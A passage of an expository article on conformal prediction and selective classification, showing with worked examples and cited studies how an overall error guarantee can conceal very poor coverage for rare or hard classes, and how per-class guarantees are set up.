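# Per-Group Error Guarantees for Calibrated Classifiers: How an Overall Bound Can Hide Failures in Small Classes

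## What an overall error guarantee promises

A voice assistant that hears "turn off the bedroom lights" has to decide which action the speaker wants. A program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of categories is called a classifier. For a voice assistant, the categories are intents, such as lights, music, alarms and weather. Statistical methods can provably keep a classifier's error rate below a chosen limit, regardless of how the classifier works or how the data are distributed. But the limit applies to the average over all inputs. A rare intent, a rare disease or a small demographic group contributes little to that average, so the classifier can often be wrong about it while the overall error rate stays below the limit. Other methods guarantee an error rate for each group separately, but they need more labelled data. Both kinds of guarantee use the same few procedures.

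Basu (2026) studied an assistant of this sort in *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction*. Sending a request to a large language model costs between one and five cents, so a small, cheap classifier guesses the intent first and the assistant replays a stored response for it. If the guess is wrong, the assistant does the wrong thing and nobody notices until later. That is a nuisance when the user asks about the weather, but it can do real harm when the request moves money or controls a device.

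Along with its guess, the classifier outputs a confidence score between 0 and 1. If the score reaches a threshold, the assistant acts on the guess. Otherwise, it hands the request to the language model. With a higher threshold, the assistant acts on fewer wrong guesses, but also on fewer guesses overall. Developers often try a range of thresholds on labelled data and keep one that looks good. Basu points out that this gives no statistical assurance about errors after launch. In methods with proven guarantees, the developer sets aside a calibration set of n labelled examples not used in training and chooses an error limit α, such as 10%. A fixed rule then computes the threshold from the calibration set and α.

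### Two meanings of "calibrated"

"Calibrated" has two senses in this literature. Scores are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of requests that score 0.8 turn out right. A threshold is calibrated if it was set on held-out data by the kind of rule just described. The guarantees require only a calibrated threshold.

Basu's experiments show that a classifier's error can stay within a set limit even when its scores are poorly calibrated. A small text model, trained on eight examples per intent, sorted requests from a public dataset into eight intents. It was right more than 90% of the time, yet its raw scores were between 0.15 and 0.65. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between score and observed accuracy, was 0.515 out of a maximum of 1. Basu set thresholds on these raw scores, and the error on the held-out half of the data stayed within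 the limit in every configuration. One threshold was 0.21, which would look too low to anyone who read the score as a probability.

Standard rescaling cut the gap to 0.040. Rescaling is still worth doing because when the scores fall in a narrow band, a tiny shift in the threshold sharply changes the share of requests that the assistant handles, which leaves the developer few useful settings.

### Prediction sets and abstention

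A threshold can control two kinds of output. In one, the classifier returns a prediction set, a list of labels in place of a single label, and the threshold decides which labels get onto the list. The quantity of interest is coverage, the probability that the set contains the true label. In the other, the classifier gives its single best label when confidence is high enough and abstains when it is not. The share of inputs it answers is the answer rate. (Many papers call this share "coverage" as well, so a figure of 94% coverage can mean two quite different things.)

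Which output is better depends on who receives it. A doctor given a list of three diagnoses can test for each, but an assistant cannot carry out a list of intents. On Basu's eight-intent data, prediction sets with a 10% error limit included the true intent 90.4% of the time but contained 1.67 intents on average. On a harder dataset with 20 intents, even a 20% limit produced sets averaging 4.77 intents, nearly a quarter of the labels.

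### Split conformal prediction

The simplest method for prediction sets is split conformal prediction. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, trace conformal prediction to Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman, Craig Saunders and Vladimir Vapnik, who worked it out between 1996 and 1999. Vovk developed the split version in 2002 with Harris Papadopoulos and Kostas Proedrou. It has four steps:

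1. Choose a score that is large when a label fits an input badly. A common choice is one minus the probability that the classifier assigns to the label.
2. Compute the score of the true label for each of the n calibration examples.
3. Sort the n scores and take the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. Call this value q.
4. For a new input, return every label whose score is at most q.

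For example, the true intents of nine calibration requests might score 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.17, 0.25, 0.34, 0.62 and 0.91. With an error limit of 20%, k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth smallest score is 0.62. A label therefore enters the set if the classifier gives it a probability of at least 0.38. A request rated 0.50 lights, 0.41 music and 0.09 alarms gets the set {lights, music}, and one rated 0.93 weather gets {weather}.

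The proof ranks the new request's true-label score together with the nine others. If the ten requests are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution, the new score is equally likely to hold any of the ten ranks. The set misses the true label only when the new score ranks ninth or tenth, which has a 2 in 10 chance. The formula uses n + 1 because the new request is ranked along with the n others. Barring ties, coverage lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

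The guarantee holds even if the classifier is poor, but a poor classifier yields larger prediction sets. Angelopoulos and Bates take the extreme case of scores that are pure noise. Each set is then a random sample of the labels, large enough to reach the promised coverage but useless as a prediction.

### Conformal risk control

A prediction set has a loss of 0 if it contains the true label and 1 if it misses it. Other losses can fall between 0 and 1. For example, "Dim the lights and wake me at seven" contains two intents, so a set that includes only one of them misses half and has a loss of 0.5. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2024) extends the conformal method to such cases by controlling the expected loss, called the risk.

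Let λ be a setting that makes the output more cautious as it grows, for instance by letting more labels into the set. Let B be the largest loss that can occur. The rule picks the smallest λ for which

(n/(n + 1)) × (average loss on the calibration set) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The left side is the average loss over n + 1 examples, with the unseen example assigned the largest possible loss. If that average is within the limit, so is the real average, whatever the new example turns out to be. By exchangeability, the new example is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss is also within the limit. When the loss is always 0 or 1, the rule reduces to split conformal prediction. For the nine requests above, it requires (misses + 1)/10 to be at most 0.2, which allows one miss, and the smallest cutoff with a single miss is again 0.62.

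The rule is only slightly stricter than it needs to be. For independent examples and losses that vary smoothly enough, the expected loss is at least α − 2B/(n + 1). In one experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues had a model list which of 80 kinds of object appeared in photographs, and set the limit at missing 10% of the objects on average. With 4,000 calibration images, the average share missed was 9.96% over 1,000 random splits of the data.

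However, the proof requires that the loss never rise as λ grows. Prediction sets meet this condition because adding labels cannot turn a hit into a miss. For an assistant that abstains, the share of all requests that it both answers and gets wrong (the joint error) also meets it, but the error rate among answered requests (the accepted error) does not. Suppose the assistant answers ten requests and gets only the highest-scoring one wrong. Its accepted error is 10%. If the developer raises the threshold until the assistant answers only two requests, the accepted error rises to 50%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that for losses that can rise like this, their rule can fail almost completely, with an expected loss arbitrarily close to B.

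Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, offers a partial repair. If the developer picks the lowest threshold whose observed accepted error is within α, then the true accepted error is at most

α + 2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K]/(n + 1).

K measures how unstable the choice of threshold is. It is the largest number of places that deleting one example can move the threshold in the list of examples sorted by confidence. K stays small when the scores rank right answers above wrong ones. Its expected value, E[K], is not known in advance. Angelopoulos suggests estimating it by resampling the data, so in practice the bound relies on an estimate.

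### Guarantees for the threshold actually chosen

Conformal prediction and conformal risk control guarantee a bound on expected error, averaged over both new inputs and random draws of the calibration set. But a developer draws one calibration set, uses it to set one threshold, and then serves a million requests with that threshold. If the draw was unlucky, the error rate across all those requests can exceed the bound.

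For prediction sets, the variation in coverage from one calibration set to the next is known exactly. Coverage follows a beta distribution with parameters n + 1 − l and l, where l is (n + 1)α rounded down, a result that Angelopoulos and Bates credit to Vovk. For the nine requests this is Beta(8, 2), whose mean is the guaranteed 80%, but about 44% of calibration sets give coverage below 80%, and about 20% give coverage below 70%. Larger calibration sets reduce the variation. With 1,000 examples and a 10% error limit, coverage is typically between 88% and 92%, although nearly half of calibration sets still give slightly less than 90%.

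A high-confidence guarantee specifies a failure probability δ, often 10%, and states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the chosen threshold has a true risk of at most α. This requires a more cautious threshold. With nine examples and α at 20%, even a threshold with no misses does not qualify at δ = 10%, because a classifier that misses 20% of the time has a 13% chance (0.8⁹) of no misses in nine examples.

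In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) built such a guarantee for classifiers that can abstain, which they called "selection with guaranteed risk". Their procedure sorts the calibration examples by confidence and runs a binary search for a threshold. At each step, it counts the errors among the answered examples and computes the exact binomial bound, which is the error rate at which the probability of seeing that few errors or fewer would be δ. If the bound is below α, the search moves to a looser threshold; otherwise, it moves to a stricter one. The procedure uses the confidence score only to rank the inputs, so a poor ranking makes the classifier abstain more often but doesn't invalidate the guarantee.

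They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a network that was 93.5% accurate. With about 5,000 calibration images, an error limit of 1% and a failure probability of one in a thousand, the classifier labeled 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong.

Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, did the same for prediction sets and for any loss that shrinks as the set grows. In their brain-scan example, the loss is 100 for missing a stroke and 0.1 for missing a normal scan. For each setting λ, they compute an upper confidence bound on the risk. The simplest bound, from Hoeffding's inequality, applies to losses between 0 and 1 and adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the average calibration loss. When the loss is always either 0 or 1, they recommend the exact binomial bound. They then choose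 the smallest λ for which the bound is below α at that λ and at every larger one.

### Why trying many thresholds need not cost anything

Each of these procedures checks many thresholds before settling on one, which makes it more likely that a bad threshold passes by luck. If a developer tests 100 bad thresholds and each has a 10% chance of passing by accident, the chance that at least one passes can be far above 10%. The Bonferroni correction is a crude remedy that divides δ by the number of thresholds, so each bad threshold can have at most a 0.1% chance of passing. Geifman and El-Yaniv use a smaller correction. Their binary search on 5,000 examples takes 13 steps, so they divide δ by 13.

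*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) showed how to avoid the penalty altogether. For each threshold, the developer tests the hypothesis that the risk exceeds α. The p-value is the chance of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were exactly α. The developer works through the thresholds in an order fixed beforehand, usually from strictest to loosest, gives each test the full δ, and stops at the first test that does not reject its hypothesis.

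An invented example, with α and δ both at 10%, shows the mechanics:

| Threshold | Answered | Wrong | Observed error | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 1 | 1.7% | 0.014 | pass |
| 0.90 | 100 | 4 | 4.0% | 0.024 | pass |
| 0.80 | 150 | 9 | 6.0% | 0.060 | pass |
| 0.70 | 200 | 17 | 8.5% | 0.28 | stop |

The developer deploys the threshold 0.80. At 0.70 the observed error is under the limit, but a classifier with a true error rate of 10% would have an observed error this low more than a quarter of the time, so the evidence is too weak. Under the Bonferroni correction, each of the four tests would need a p-value of at most 0.025. Then 0.80 would fail, and the assistant would answer 100 of these requests instead of 150.

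Each test can use the whole of δ because the procedure can approve an unsafe threshold only if it passes the first one on the list whose true risk exceeds α. The chance of that is at most δ. Every threshold before it is safe, and if it fails its test, the procedure stops before testing any of the later ones. Statisticians call this fixed sequence testing. *Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees* (2022) uses it to grow lists of recommendations step by step, and refers readers to a 2003 paper by Wiens.

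Any order of testing the thresholds is valid if it is chosen without using the calibration data, but a bad order can stop the search early. The strictest thresholds can cause this because they leave so few answered examples that even zero errors is weak evidence of a low error rate. In an image-classification experiment with 5,000 calibration images, Learn then Test skipped every threshold that left fewer than 25 answered examples.

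Risk-controlling prediction sets avoid the penalty by the same reasoning. Their risk only falls as λ grows, so a single point separates unsafe settings from safe ones. The rule can choose an unsafe setting only if the confidence bound fails at that point, which again has probability at most δ. Learn then Test does not require this steady fall in risk, so it can handle accepted error.

Basu tried 100 thresholds on 549 calibration requests, with both α and δ at 10% and joint error as the risk. With a Hoeffding bound and the Bonferroni correction, the margin added to the observed error was 7.9 percentage points, and the assistant answered 73.8% of requests. Fixed sequence testing cut the margin to 4.6 points and raised the answer rate to 94.0%. Basu mistakenly presents the Bonferroni-corrected version as the standard form of risk-controlling prediction sets. The theorem in Bates and colleagues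 has no such correction, and joint error satisfies its condition, so the 20-point gain comes from removing a correction that this problem never needed.

### What the guarantees average over

In an expected-value guarantee, α limits the average error over both calibration sets and future inputs. In a high-confidence guarantee, α limits the average error over future inputs for the threshold in use, and δ limits the probability that the calibration set produces a threshold that breaks this limit. Neither guarantee limits the probability of error on a particular request, so an assistant with a 10% limit may be nearly certain to fail on some requests and to succeed on others.

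Both kinds of guarantee need calibration examples that are exchangeable with future inputs, and this is enough for the expected-value kind. The proofs behind the high-confidence methods make the stronger assumption that examples are drawn independently from one population, because a binomial calculation multiplies probabilities together. Examples drawn without replacement from a finite archive, for instance, are exchangeable but not independent. Both assumptions fail if people start phrasing their requests differently after launch.

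A system's own design can also break exchangeability. The classifier in *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2026) abstains on low-confidence inputs and returns prediction sets for the rest. If the developer computes the confidence cutoff from the calibration examples alone, the cutoff depends on those examples but not on the new input, so the counting argument no longer applies to the accepted examples. Xu and colleagues restore exchangeability by computing the cutoff from the calibration inputs and the new input together, which requires repeating the calculation for every request. A variant that needs less computation reuses one cutoff and gives a high-confidence guarantee instead. It performed almost identically on two datasets.

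Even when the assumptions hold, the guarantee applies to an average over all kinds of future inputs, weighted by how often each kind arrives. An intent that makes up 1% of the traffic gets 1% of the weight, whichever guarantee the developer has chosen.

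## How a good average can contain a failing class

An overall error rate is a weighted average. Suppose every input belongs to exactly one group g, such as an intent or a disease. Write p_g for the group's share of the population and R_g for its risk, the average loss among its members. Then

overall risk = sum over all groups of p_g × R_g.

Bhattacharyya, Ding and Barber (2026), in *Conformal prediction with macro-coverage guarantees*, write the same identity for coverage.

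Suppose a voice assistant receives 10,000 requests, most about music and a few about door locks, and its developer has set an error limit of 5%.

| Intent | Requests | Error rate | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 9,500 | 1% | 95 |
| Door locks | 500 | 60% | 300 |
| All | 10,000 | 3.95% | 395 |

The assistant gets most lock requests wrong, yet it is 105 errors below its overall limit. If it made 105 more errors, all on lock requests, its error rate on those requests would be 81% and its overall rate would be exactly 5%.

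### How far one group can fail

Losses are never negative, so no group's term in the sum can exceed the total. If the overall risk is at most α, then p_g × R_g is at most α, and therefore

R_g ≤ α / p_g.

For music, dividing the 5% overall limit by the group's 95% share gives a bound of about 5.3%, which is nearly as good as a separate 5% limit. For door locks, which have a 5% share, the bound is 100%, so it allows any error rate. Any group whose share is at most α can fail every time without breaking the overall limit. Under a high-confidence guarantee, all the group bounds hold whenever the overall risk is at most α, so they add no extra probability of failure.

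*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a medical example. A doctor gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure, and the ranges are right for 95% of patients. They could still be wrong for every patient under 25, provided they are right often enough for older patients. By the formula, this can happen only if patients under 25 make up at most 5% of the clinic. With many classes, nearly every class can be that small. If a classifier has 1,000 equally common labels and a 10% error limit, its prediction sets could always leave out the same 100 labels.

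For a classifier that abstains, the weights depend on which error rate the developer limits. Joint error weights each group by its share of all inputs, while accepted error uses its share of the answered inputs. Suppose the assistant answers 95% of the 9,500 music requests and 40% of the 500 lock requests, or 9,025 and 200 respectively. Lock requests then fall from 5% of all requests to 2.2% of the answered ones. The more often the assistant abstains on lock requests, the less its error rate on the ones it answers affects the accepted error.

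A developer can protect a small group by tightening the overall limit. Guaranteeing a risk of at most α in a group with share p_g requires an overall limit of α × p_g. For door locks this is 5% × 5%, or 0.25%, which allows 25 errors in 10,000 requests. Even if all 25 errors are on lock requests, the error rate for locks is 25 in 500, or 5%. Barber and colleagues prove this as a lemma but call the solution unsatisfactory, because it makes the predictions far too cautious for everyone. In their example, guaranteeing 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients requires prediction ranges with 99.5% coverage overall. They also show that no method can do much better if it has to protect every conceivable group of that size. Developers can avoid this excess caution by naming a limited number of groups in advance.

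### Why the misses gather in the same classes

A class can fail unnoticed, and the way calibration works makes this likely. Split conformal prediction pools the true-label scores of all n calibration examples and sets a threshold that roughly a share α of them exceed. The misses are therefore the examples with the worst scores, whichever classes they come from. The method also makes nearly as many misses as α allows, since coverage exceeds 1 − α by at most 1/(n + 1).

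Suppose a classifier is calibrated on 1,000 requests, 950 about music and 50 about door locks, with a 5% error limit. The threshold is the 951st smallest score, which leaves 49 requests above it. Suppose these are 9 music requests and 40 lock requests, the only ones scoring above 0.5. The prediction sets then contain the true intent for 941 of the 950 music requests (99.1%) but only 10 of the 50 lock requests (20%). Overall coverage is still 95.1%. If those 40 lock requests had scored 0.99 instead of 0.6, the threshold would be the same, because it depends only on how many scores are above it.

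Rare classes tend to have bad scores partly because there are few training examples of them. But a perfect classifier would have the same problem. Suppose two diseases sometimes produce identical scans, and among patients with such scans one disease is 19 times as common as the other. The correct probabilities are then 95% and 5%. If the score is one minus the probability, the rare disease scores 0.95, and a threshold of 0.9 excludes it from the prediction set of every patient with such a scan, including the 5% who have it.

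Leaving out unlikely labels also keeps prediction sets small. If the probabilities are correct, a single cutoff on them gives the smallest average set for a given overall coverage. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, tested such a cutoff on Pl@ntNet-300K, a collection of plant photographs with 1,081 species, most of them rare. With a 90% overall target, the sets contained only 1.57 species on average, but 421 species had coverage of 50% or less. The researchers then divided each probability by the species' frequency in the training data and calibrated a shared threshold on the result. The number of species with coverage of 50% or less fell to 180, and the average set grew to 2.57 species. Frequency explains much of the failure. The counts are rough because 69% of the species have fewer than ten test images, and coverage measured on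 a single image can only be 0% or 100%.

### Four drug-screening datasets

With two classes, the weighted average implies a simple exchange. If overall coverage is exactly on target, then

rare class's shortfall = common class's surplus × (common share / rare share).

Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov (2026), in *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening*, checked this on data from drug discovery, where chemists use classifiers to decide which compounds to test in the laboratory. One dataset records whether each of 2,039 compounds passes from the blood into the brain, and about a quarter do not. The researchers trained a random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees, on half of the compounds, calibrated it on a quarter and tested it on the rest. They repeated this over ten random splits with a 90% target.

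Overall coverage was 90.2%. The common class had 98.1% coverage, a surplus of 8.1 points over the 90% target. There were 3.26 common compounds for every rare one, so the formula gives the rare class a shortfall of 26.4 points, or 63.6% coverage. Its measured coverage was 64.8%.

The formula needs the common class's surplus, which is unknown until the classifier is run, although the paper presents this as a prediction from class shares alone. The class shares do give the worst case in advance. The surplus cannot exceed α, because coverage cannot exceed 100%, and putting α into the formula gives the bound α / p_g again. The table lists that worst case beside the coverage the researchers measured on four datasets.

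| What the classifier predicts | Rare class's share | Lowest coverage a 90% overall guarantee permits | Measured coverage of the rare class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking of an enzyme (BACE) | 45.7% | 78.1% | 89.4% |
| Passage into the brain (BBBP) | 23.5% | 57.4% | 64.8% |
| A cellular stress response (Tox21) | 16.2% | 38.2% | 38.9% |
| Toxicity in clinical trials (ClinTox) | 7.6% | 0% | 4.2% |

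On the stress-response data, the common class had nearly perfect coverage and almost all the misses were in the rare class, which is close to the worst result the guarantee allows. The trial-toxicity figure is imprecise because each test set contained only about 28 toxic compounds, but even a large error would leave coverage far below 90%.

The usual summary figures did not reveal the problem. Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov also treated the brain-passage classifier as one that abstains, counting a set with one label as an answer and a set with two as an abstention. Overall, it answered for 95% of the compounds, and 89.7% of those answers were correct. Among compounds that do not reach the brain, it answered for 84%, and only 58.4% of those answers were correct.

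Rescaling the probabilities would not have helped. The random forest's scores were already close to observed frequencies, with an expected calibration error of 0.041. Temperature scaling, a common correction that makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme, keeps the scores in the same order with two classes. The threshold is a position in that order, so the prediction sets stay the same.

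### Rarity and difficulty

A class's coverage under a shared threshold is the share of its true-label scores at or below that threshold. A rare class is at risk of low coverage because it has little influence on the threshold and often has higher scores. But a rare class that is easy to distinguish can have near-perfect coverage, while a common class that is hard to classify can fall short. For example, if a hard class makes up 60% of the data and has 84% coverage, and an easy class makes up the other 40% and has 99% coverage, overall coverage is 90%. A large share does limit how high a class's error rate can be. If the overall error rate is at most 10%, a class that makes up 60% of the data can have an error rate of at most 16.7%.

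A class can have low coverage because it is difficult, even if it is not rare. In *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) ran standard split conformal prediction with a 90% target on 50,000 randomly chosen images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes of roughly equal size. Overall coverage was 89.8%, but it was 99.2% for flamingos and 50.8% for water jugs, so the prediction sets left out the right answer for about half of the water jugs. Water jugs are no rarer than flamingos in ImageNet, but they are harder to tell from other objects. Because each class is about a thousandth of the data, the missed water jugs add only about 0.05 percentage points to the overall error.

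*Predicted Class Correction* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) found a similar gap. The experiment removed 300 ImageNet classes from the calibration set, computed a shared 90% threshold from the other 700, and measured coverage on about 1,168 images per class. The worst of the removed classes, a type of audio equipment, had 65.8% coverage. With that many images, chance would move the figure by only a few points.

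Octadion and colleagues then tried to use the classifier's final layer to predict how far each class's threshold should move. This layer stores a list of weights for each class, and classes with the most similar lists tend to be easy to confuse. A regression on the size of these weights, their distances from other classes' weights and the class's frequency raised the worst class's coverage by 5.8 points without enlarging the average prediction set. A regression on frequency alone produced no gain, but this is weak evidence against rarity as a cause because ImageNet classes hardly differ in frequency. The Pl@ntNet results, where adjusting for frequency more than halved the number of failing species, are better evidence on whether rarity is a cause.

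The brain-passage data also separate the two causes, because the researchers changed the model while the rare class's share stayed the same. Coverage of that class was 64.8% with the random forest and 63.3% with a neural network that reads the molecule's structure as a graph. It rose to 72.4% with a language model pretrained on millions of molecules written as text, but this was still almost 18 points below the target. Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov attribute the rise to better probabilities for the rare class.

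The same researchers found that when the random forest returned a single label, its errors were concentrated among the plainest molecules. It was wrong about 9 of 13 rare-class compounds built on a bare benzene ring, a structure found in both classes. It made no such errors on compounds with complex, distinctive ring systems. These counts come from one random split and involve few compounds, but they fit the view that resemblance to the common class causes many of the errors.

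### Melanoma and other medical images

In medicine, the class with the worst coverage can be the one that matters most. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2023), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, trained five neural networks on HAM10K, a collection of skin images showing seven conditions. Their average accuracy was 77.8%. The researchers calibrated each network on ten random samples of 500 images and averaged the results.

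Overall coverage matched the target, but the only class above the target was nevus, a common and usually harmless mole. The other six classes fell below it, including melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The paper plots coverage for each class as curves and gives no number for melanoma, so it is clearer that melanoma's coverage was too low than by how much.

Melanoma coverage on the skin images fell short of the target even though Mehrtens and colleagues used a score designed to make coverage more even across different inputs. This score, adaptive prediction sets (APS), adds up the probabilities of all the labels that the classifier ranks above the one being scored, plus some or all of that label's own. A confident, correct answer can therefore have a high score, whereas one minus its probability would be close to zero. With APS, the common class's scores no longer pile up near zero, and the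 threshold moves less in that class's favour.

*Adaptive Conformal Redistribution for Inter-class Transitional Uncertainty in Medical Image Classification* (2026) reports a milder case on ISIC, another collection of skin images. Overall coverage was 89.9%, with 91.8% for nevus and lower figures for two kinds of keratosis (rough or scaly growths on the skin). The paper also reports a more severe case on images of oral cancer, where one minority class had only 44.1% coverage against an 80% target. That class's coverage rose to 76.2% after the researchers added altered copies of images to the data, a step called augmentation. This suggests that better training can repair much of a class's shortfall without changing the calibration rule. However, the percentages are consistent with test sets of just 34 images before augmentation and 42 after it, so part of the rise could be due to chance or a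 change in the test images.

### Fifteen imbalanced datasets

Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026) made the broadest measurement, in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*. They collected 15 public tabular datasets, each with two classes, on subjects such as credit default, card fraud, hospital readmission and truck failures. On each dataset they trained seven kinds of classifier, with three treatments of the probabilities and ten random splits, for a total of 3,150 runs. The target was 90% overall coverage.

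With one shared threshold, the minority class had an average coverage of 30.5%. With a separate threshold for each class, it had 92.2%.

The first figure depends heavily on which datasets were averaged. In nine of the 15, the minority class makes up less than 10% of the data, so a 90% overall guarantee permits zero coverage for that class. In the other six, the minority share ranges from 11.2% to 30%, and the lowest permitted coverage for the minority class ranges from about 11% to 67%. Across all 15 datasets, the lowest permitted average for minority-class coverage is about 18%.

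The same calculation shows where the failure lies. If the six datasets with larger minority classes stayed at or above their lowest permitted coverage, the other nine must have averaged 21% or less to produce an overall average of 30.5%. The individual results that Singh and colleagues report fit this:

| Dataset | Minority share | Lowest permitted coverage | Measured, shared threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
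| Credit card default | 22.1% | 54.8% | 57.7% |
| Software defects | 6.9% | 0% | 7.6% |
| Dangerous rock bursts in mines | 6.6% | 0% | 4.0% |
| Truck air-pressure failures | 1.7% | 0% | 0.8% |

The truck figure is for gradient-boosted models, which build decision trees one after another to correct earlier errors. Almost every prediction set they produced for a truck with a failing air-pressure system left out the failure. A class can also have poor coverage without being very rare. In the credit data, more than a fifth of the customers defaulted, yet coverage for them was only three points above the worst case.

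The choice of score also accounts for much of the shortfall. The 30.5% coverage came from using one minus the probability as the score, which lets the common class's scores gather near zero. On the same datasets, a shared threshold on the APS score covered 55.6% of the minority class. This removed about 25 of the 59.5 points between 30.5% and the target, while the average set grew only from 1.04 labels to 1.09. RAPS, a variant that penalizes low-ranked labels to keep the sets small, covered 48.7%.

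With more classes, a score that makes coverage more even can require much larger prediction sets. In their 2023 ImageNet experiments, Ding and colleagues measured how far each class's coverage was from 90%, in either direction. Using one minus the probability as the score gave an average distance of 5.2 percentage points and an average prediction set of 1.9 labels. APS reduced the distance to 2.6 points but increased the average set to about 26 labels. Neither score guarantees coverage for any single class when all classes share a threshold.

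## What a per-group guarantee is conditioned on

Before limiting the error rate in each group, a developer has to decide how to group requests. The groups can be based on the true label (what the customer wanted), the predicted label (what the classifier predicted the customer wanted) or an attribute of the input, such as its language. The same data can give very different error rates depending on which is used.

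Suppose a bank's assistant sorts 1,000 requests into three intents and acts on all of them.

| What the customer wanted | Taken as "report fraud" | Taken as "transfer money" | Taken as "check balance" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report fraud | 30 | 15 | 5 | 50 |
| Transfer money | 2 | 190 | 8 | 200 |
| Check balance | 3 | 45 | 702 | 750 |
| Total | 35 | 250 | 715 | 1,000 |

The assistant gets 78 requests wrong, an overall error rate of 7.8%. The rows give the error rate by true label. Of the 50 fraud reports, the assistant misses 20, or 40%. The columns give the error rate by predicted label. Of the 250 requests the assistant treats as transfers, 60 were something else, so 24% of those actions are wrong. This problem isn't visible in the row for transfers, where the error rate is only 5% (10 of the 200 customers who wanted a transfer got something else).

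The table cannot show error rates by attribute, such as language or a demographic attribute, because that requires also recording the attribute for each request. If 100 of the requests were in Spanish and the assistant got 25 of those wrong, its error rate would be 25% in Spanish and 5.9% in other languages.

In symbols, let Y be the true label, Ŷ the predicted label and A the attribute. The three error rates for a group g are

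- by true label: P(Ŷ ≠ Y given Y = g)
- by predicted label: P(Ŷ ≠ Y given Ŷ = g)
- by attribute: P(Ŷ ≠ Y given A = g).

Error by predicted label depends on how common each intent is. If twice as many customers check their balance and the assistant confuses intents at the same rates, it mislabels 90 balance checks as transfers instead of 45. The share of predicted transfers that are wrong rises from 24% to 36%, while the error rate for each true intent stays the same. For the same reason, as *Powerful batch conformal prediction for classification* (2024) points out, coverage guarantees that condition on the true labels hold however unbalanced the classes become.

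A low error rate for every predicted label does not imply a low one for every true label. Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, make this point about disease screening. Suppose a specialist clinic tests 950 people who have a disease and 50 who do not. The classifier labels 949 of the sick and 30 of the healthy as sick. Only 3.1% of its "sick" labels are wrong (30 of 979) and 4.8% of its "healthy" labels (1 of 21), yet it labels 60% of the healthy people as sick. *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (2025) therefore checks an abstaining classifier's answers by predicted label and by true label, and in its experiments looks for at least 95% accuracy within every label of both kinds.

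### What the classifier has to go on

A developer can give each group its own threshold only if the system can determine which threshold to apply when a request arrives. This is easy when groups are defined by an attribute such as language, or by the predicted label, which the classifier computes from the input. The true label, however, is unknown at that point.

Prediction sets have a way around this. As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, the method supposes in turn that each candidate label is the true one, and compares its score with the calibration scores of examples that really have that label. If q_c is the threshold for label c and s(x, c) is the score of label c for input x, the prediction set is

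all labels c for which s(x, c) ≤ q_c.

Suppose the score is one minus the classifier's probability, and the thresholds are 0.90 for fraud reports, 0.40 for transfers and 0.20 for balance checks. The set then includes fraud reports if their probability is at least 10%, transfers if theirs is at least 60%, and balance checks if theirs is at least 80%. A request rated 15% fraud, 65% transfer and 20% balance gets the set {report fraud, transfer money}.

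If the customer is reporting fraud, the set misses the true label only when the fraud score exceeds the fraud threshold. The other two comparisons only determine whether the set includes wrong labels. The fraud score is exchangeable with the calibration scores of earlier fraud reports, so the ranking argument for split conformal prediction applies within the class. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference with Many Classes* (2026) states the resulting guarantee as coverage of at least 1 − α for each true label.

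*Uncertainty Guarantees on Automated Precision Weeding using Conformal Prediction* (2025) applies this rule to a machine that has to tell weeds from crops and background. The machine is meant to destroy weeds, so a guarantee for weeds matters more than one for the other two classes.

An abstaining classifier decides only whether to act on its best guess. Suppose a developer wants it to require a confidence of 0.9 when the customer is reporting fraud and 0.6 when the customer wants a transfer. For one request, its best guess is "transfer money" with a confidence of 0.7. The classifier should act if the guess is right and abstain if the customer is reporting fraud, but the true intent is unknown. It could use the threshold for its predicted label, but a threshold calibrated on true transfers gives no guarantee for requests that are only predicted to be transfers. Basu's test of guarantees for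 single intents, which computed a threshold within each intent class, has the same problem.

### True-label guarantees for classifiers that abstain

The guarantee can be conditioned on the true label even though the threshold cannot depend on it. The developer knows the true labels in the calibration set and can use them to check whether a proposed rule keeps the error rate low enough in every true class. Rava and Gang built such a method for two classes.

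The classifier gives each input a score, with high values favouring class 1. The rule assigns inputs scoring above an upper threshold to class 1 and those at or below a lower threshold to class 2, and it abstains in between. For every possible pair of thresholds, the method counts right and wrong answers separately for the calibration examples in each true class. A pair passes if both sets of counts are strong enough evidence that the error rate is below its limit. The method then combines all the passing pairs into a single rule that answers whenever any of them would.

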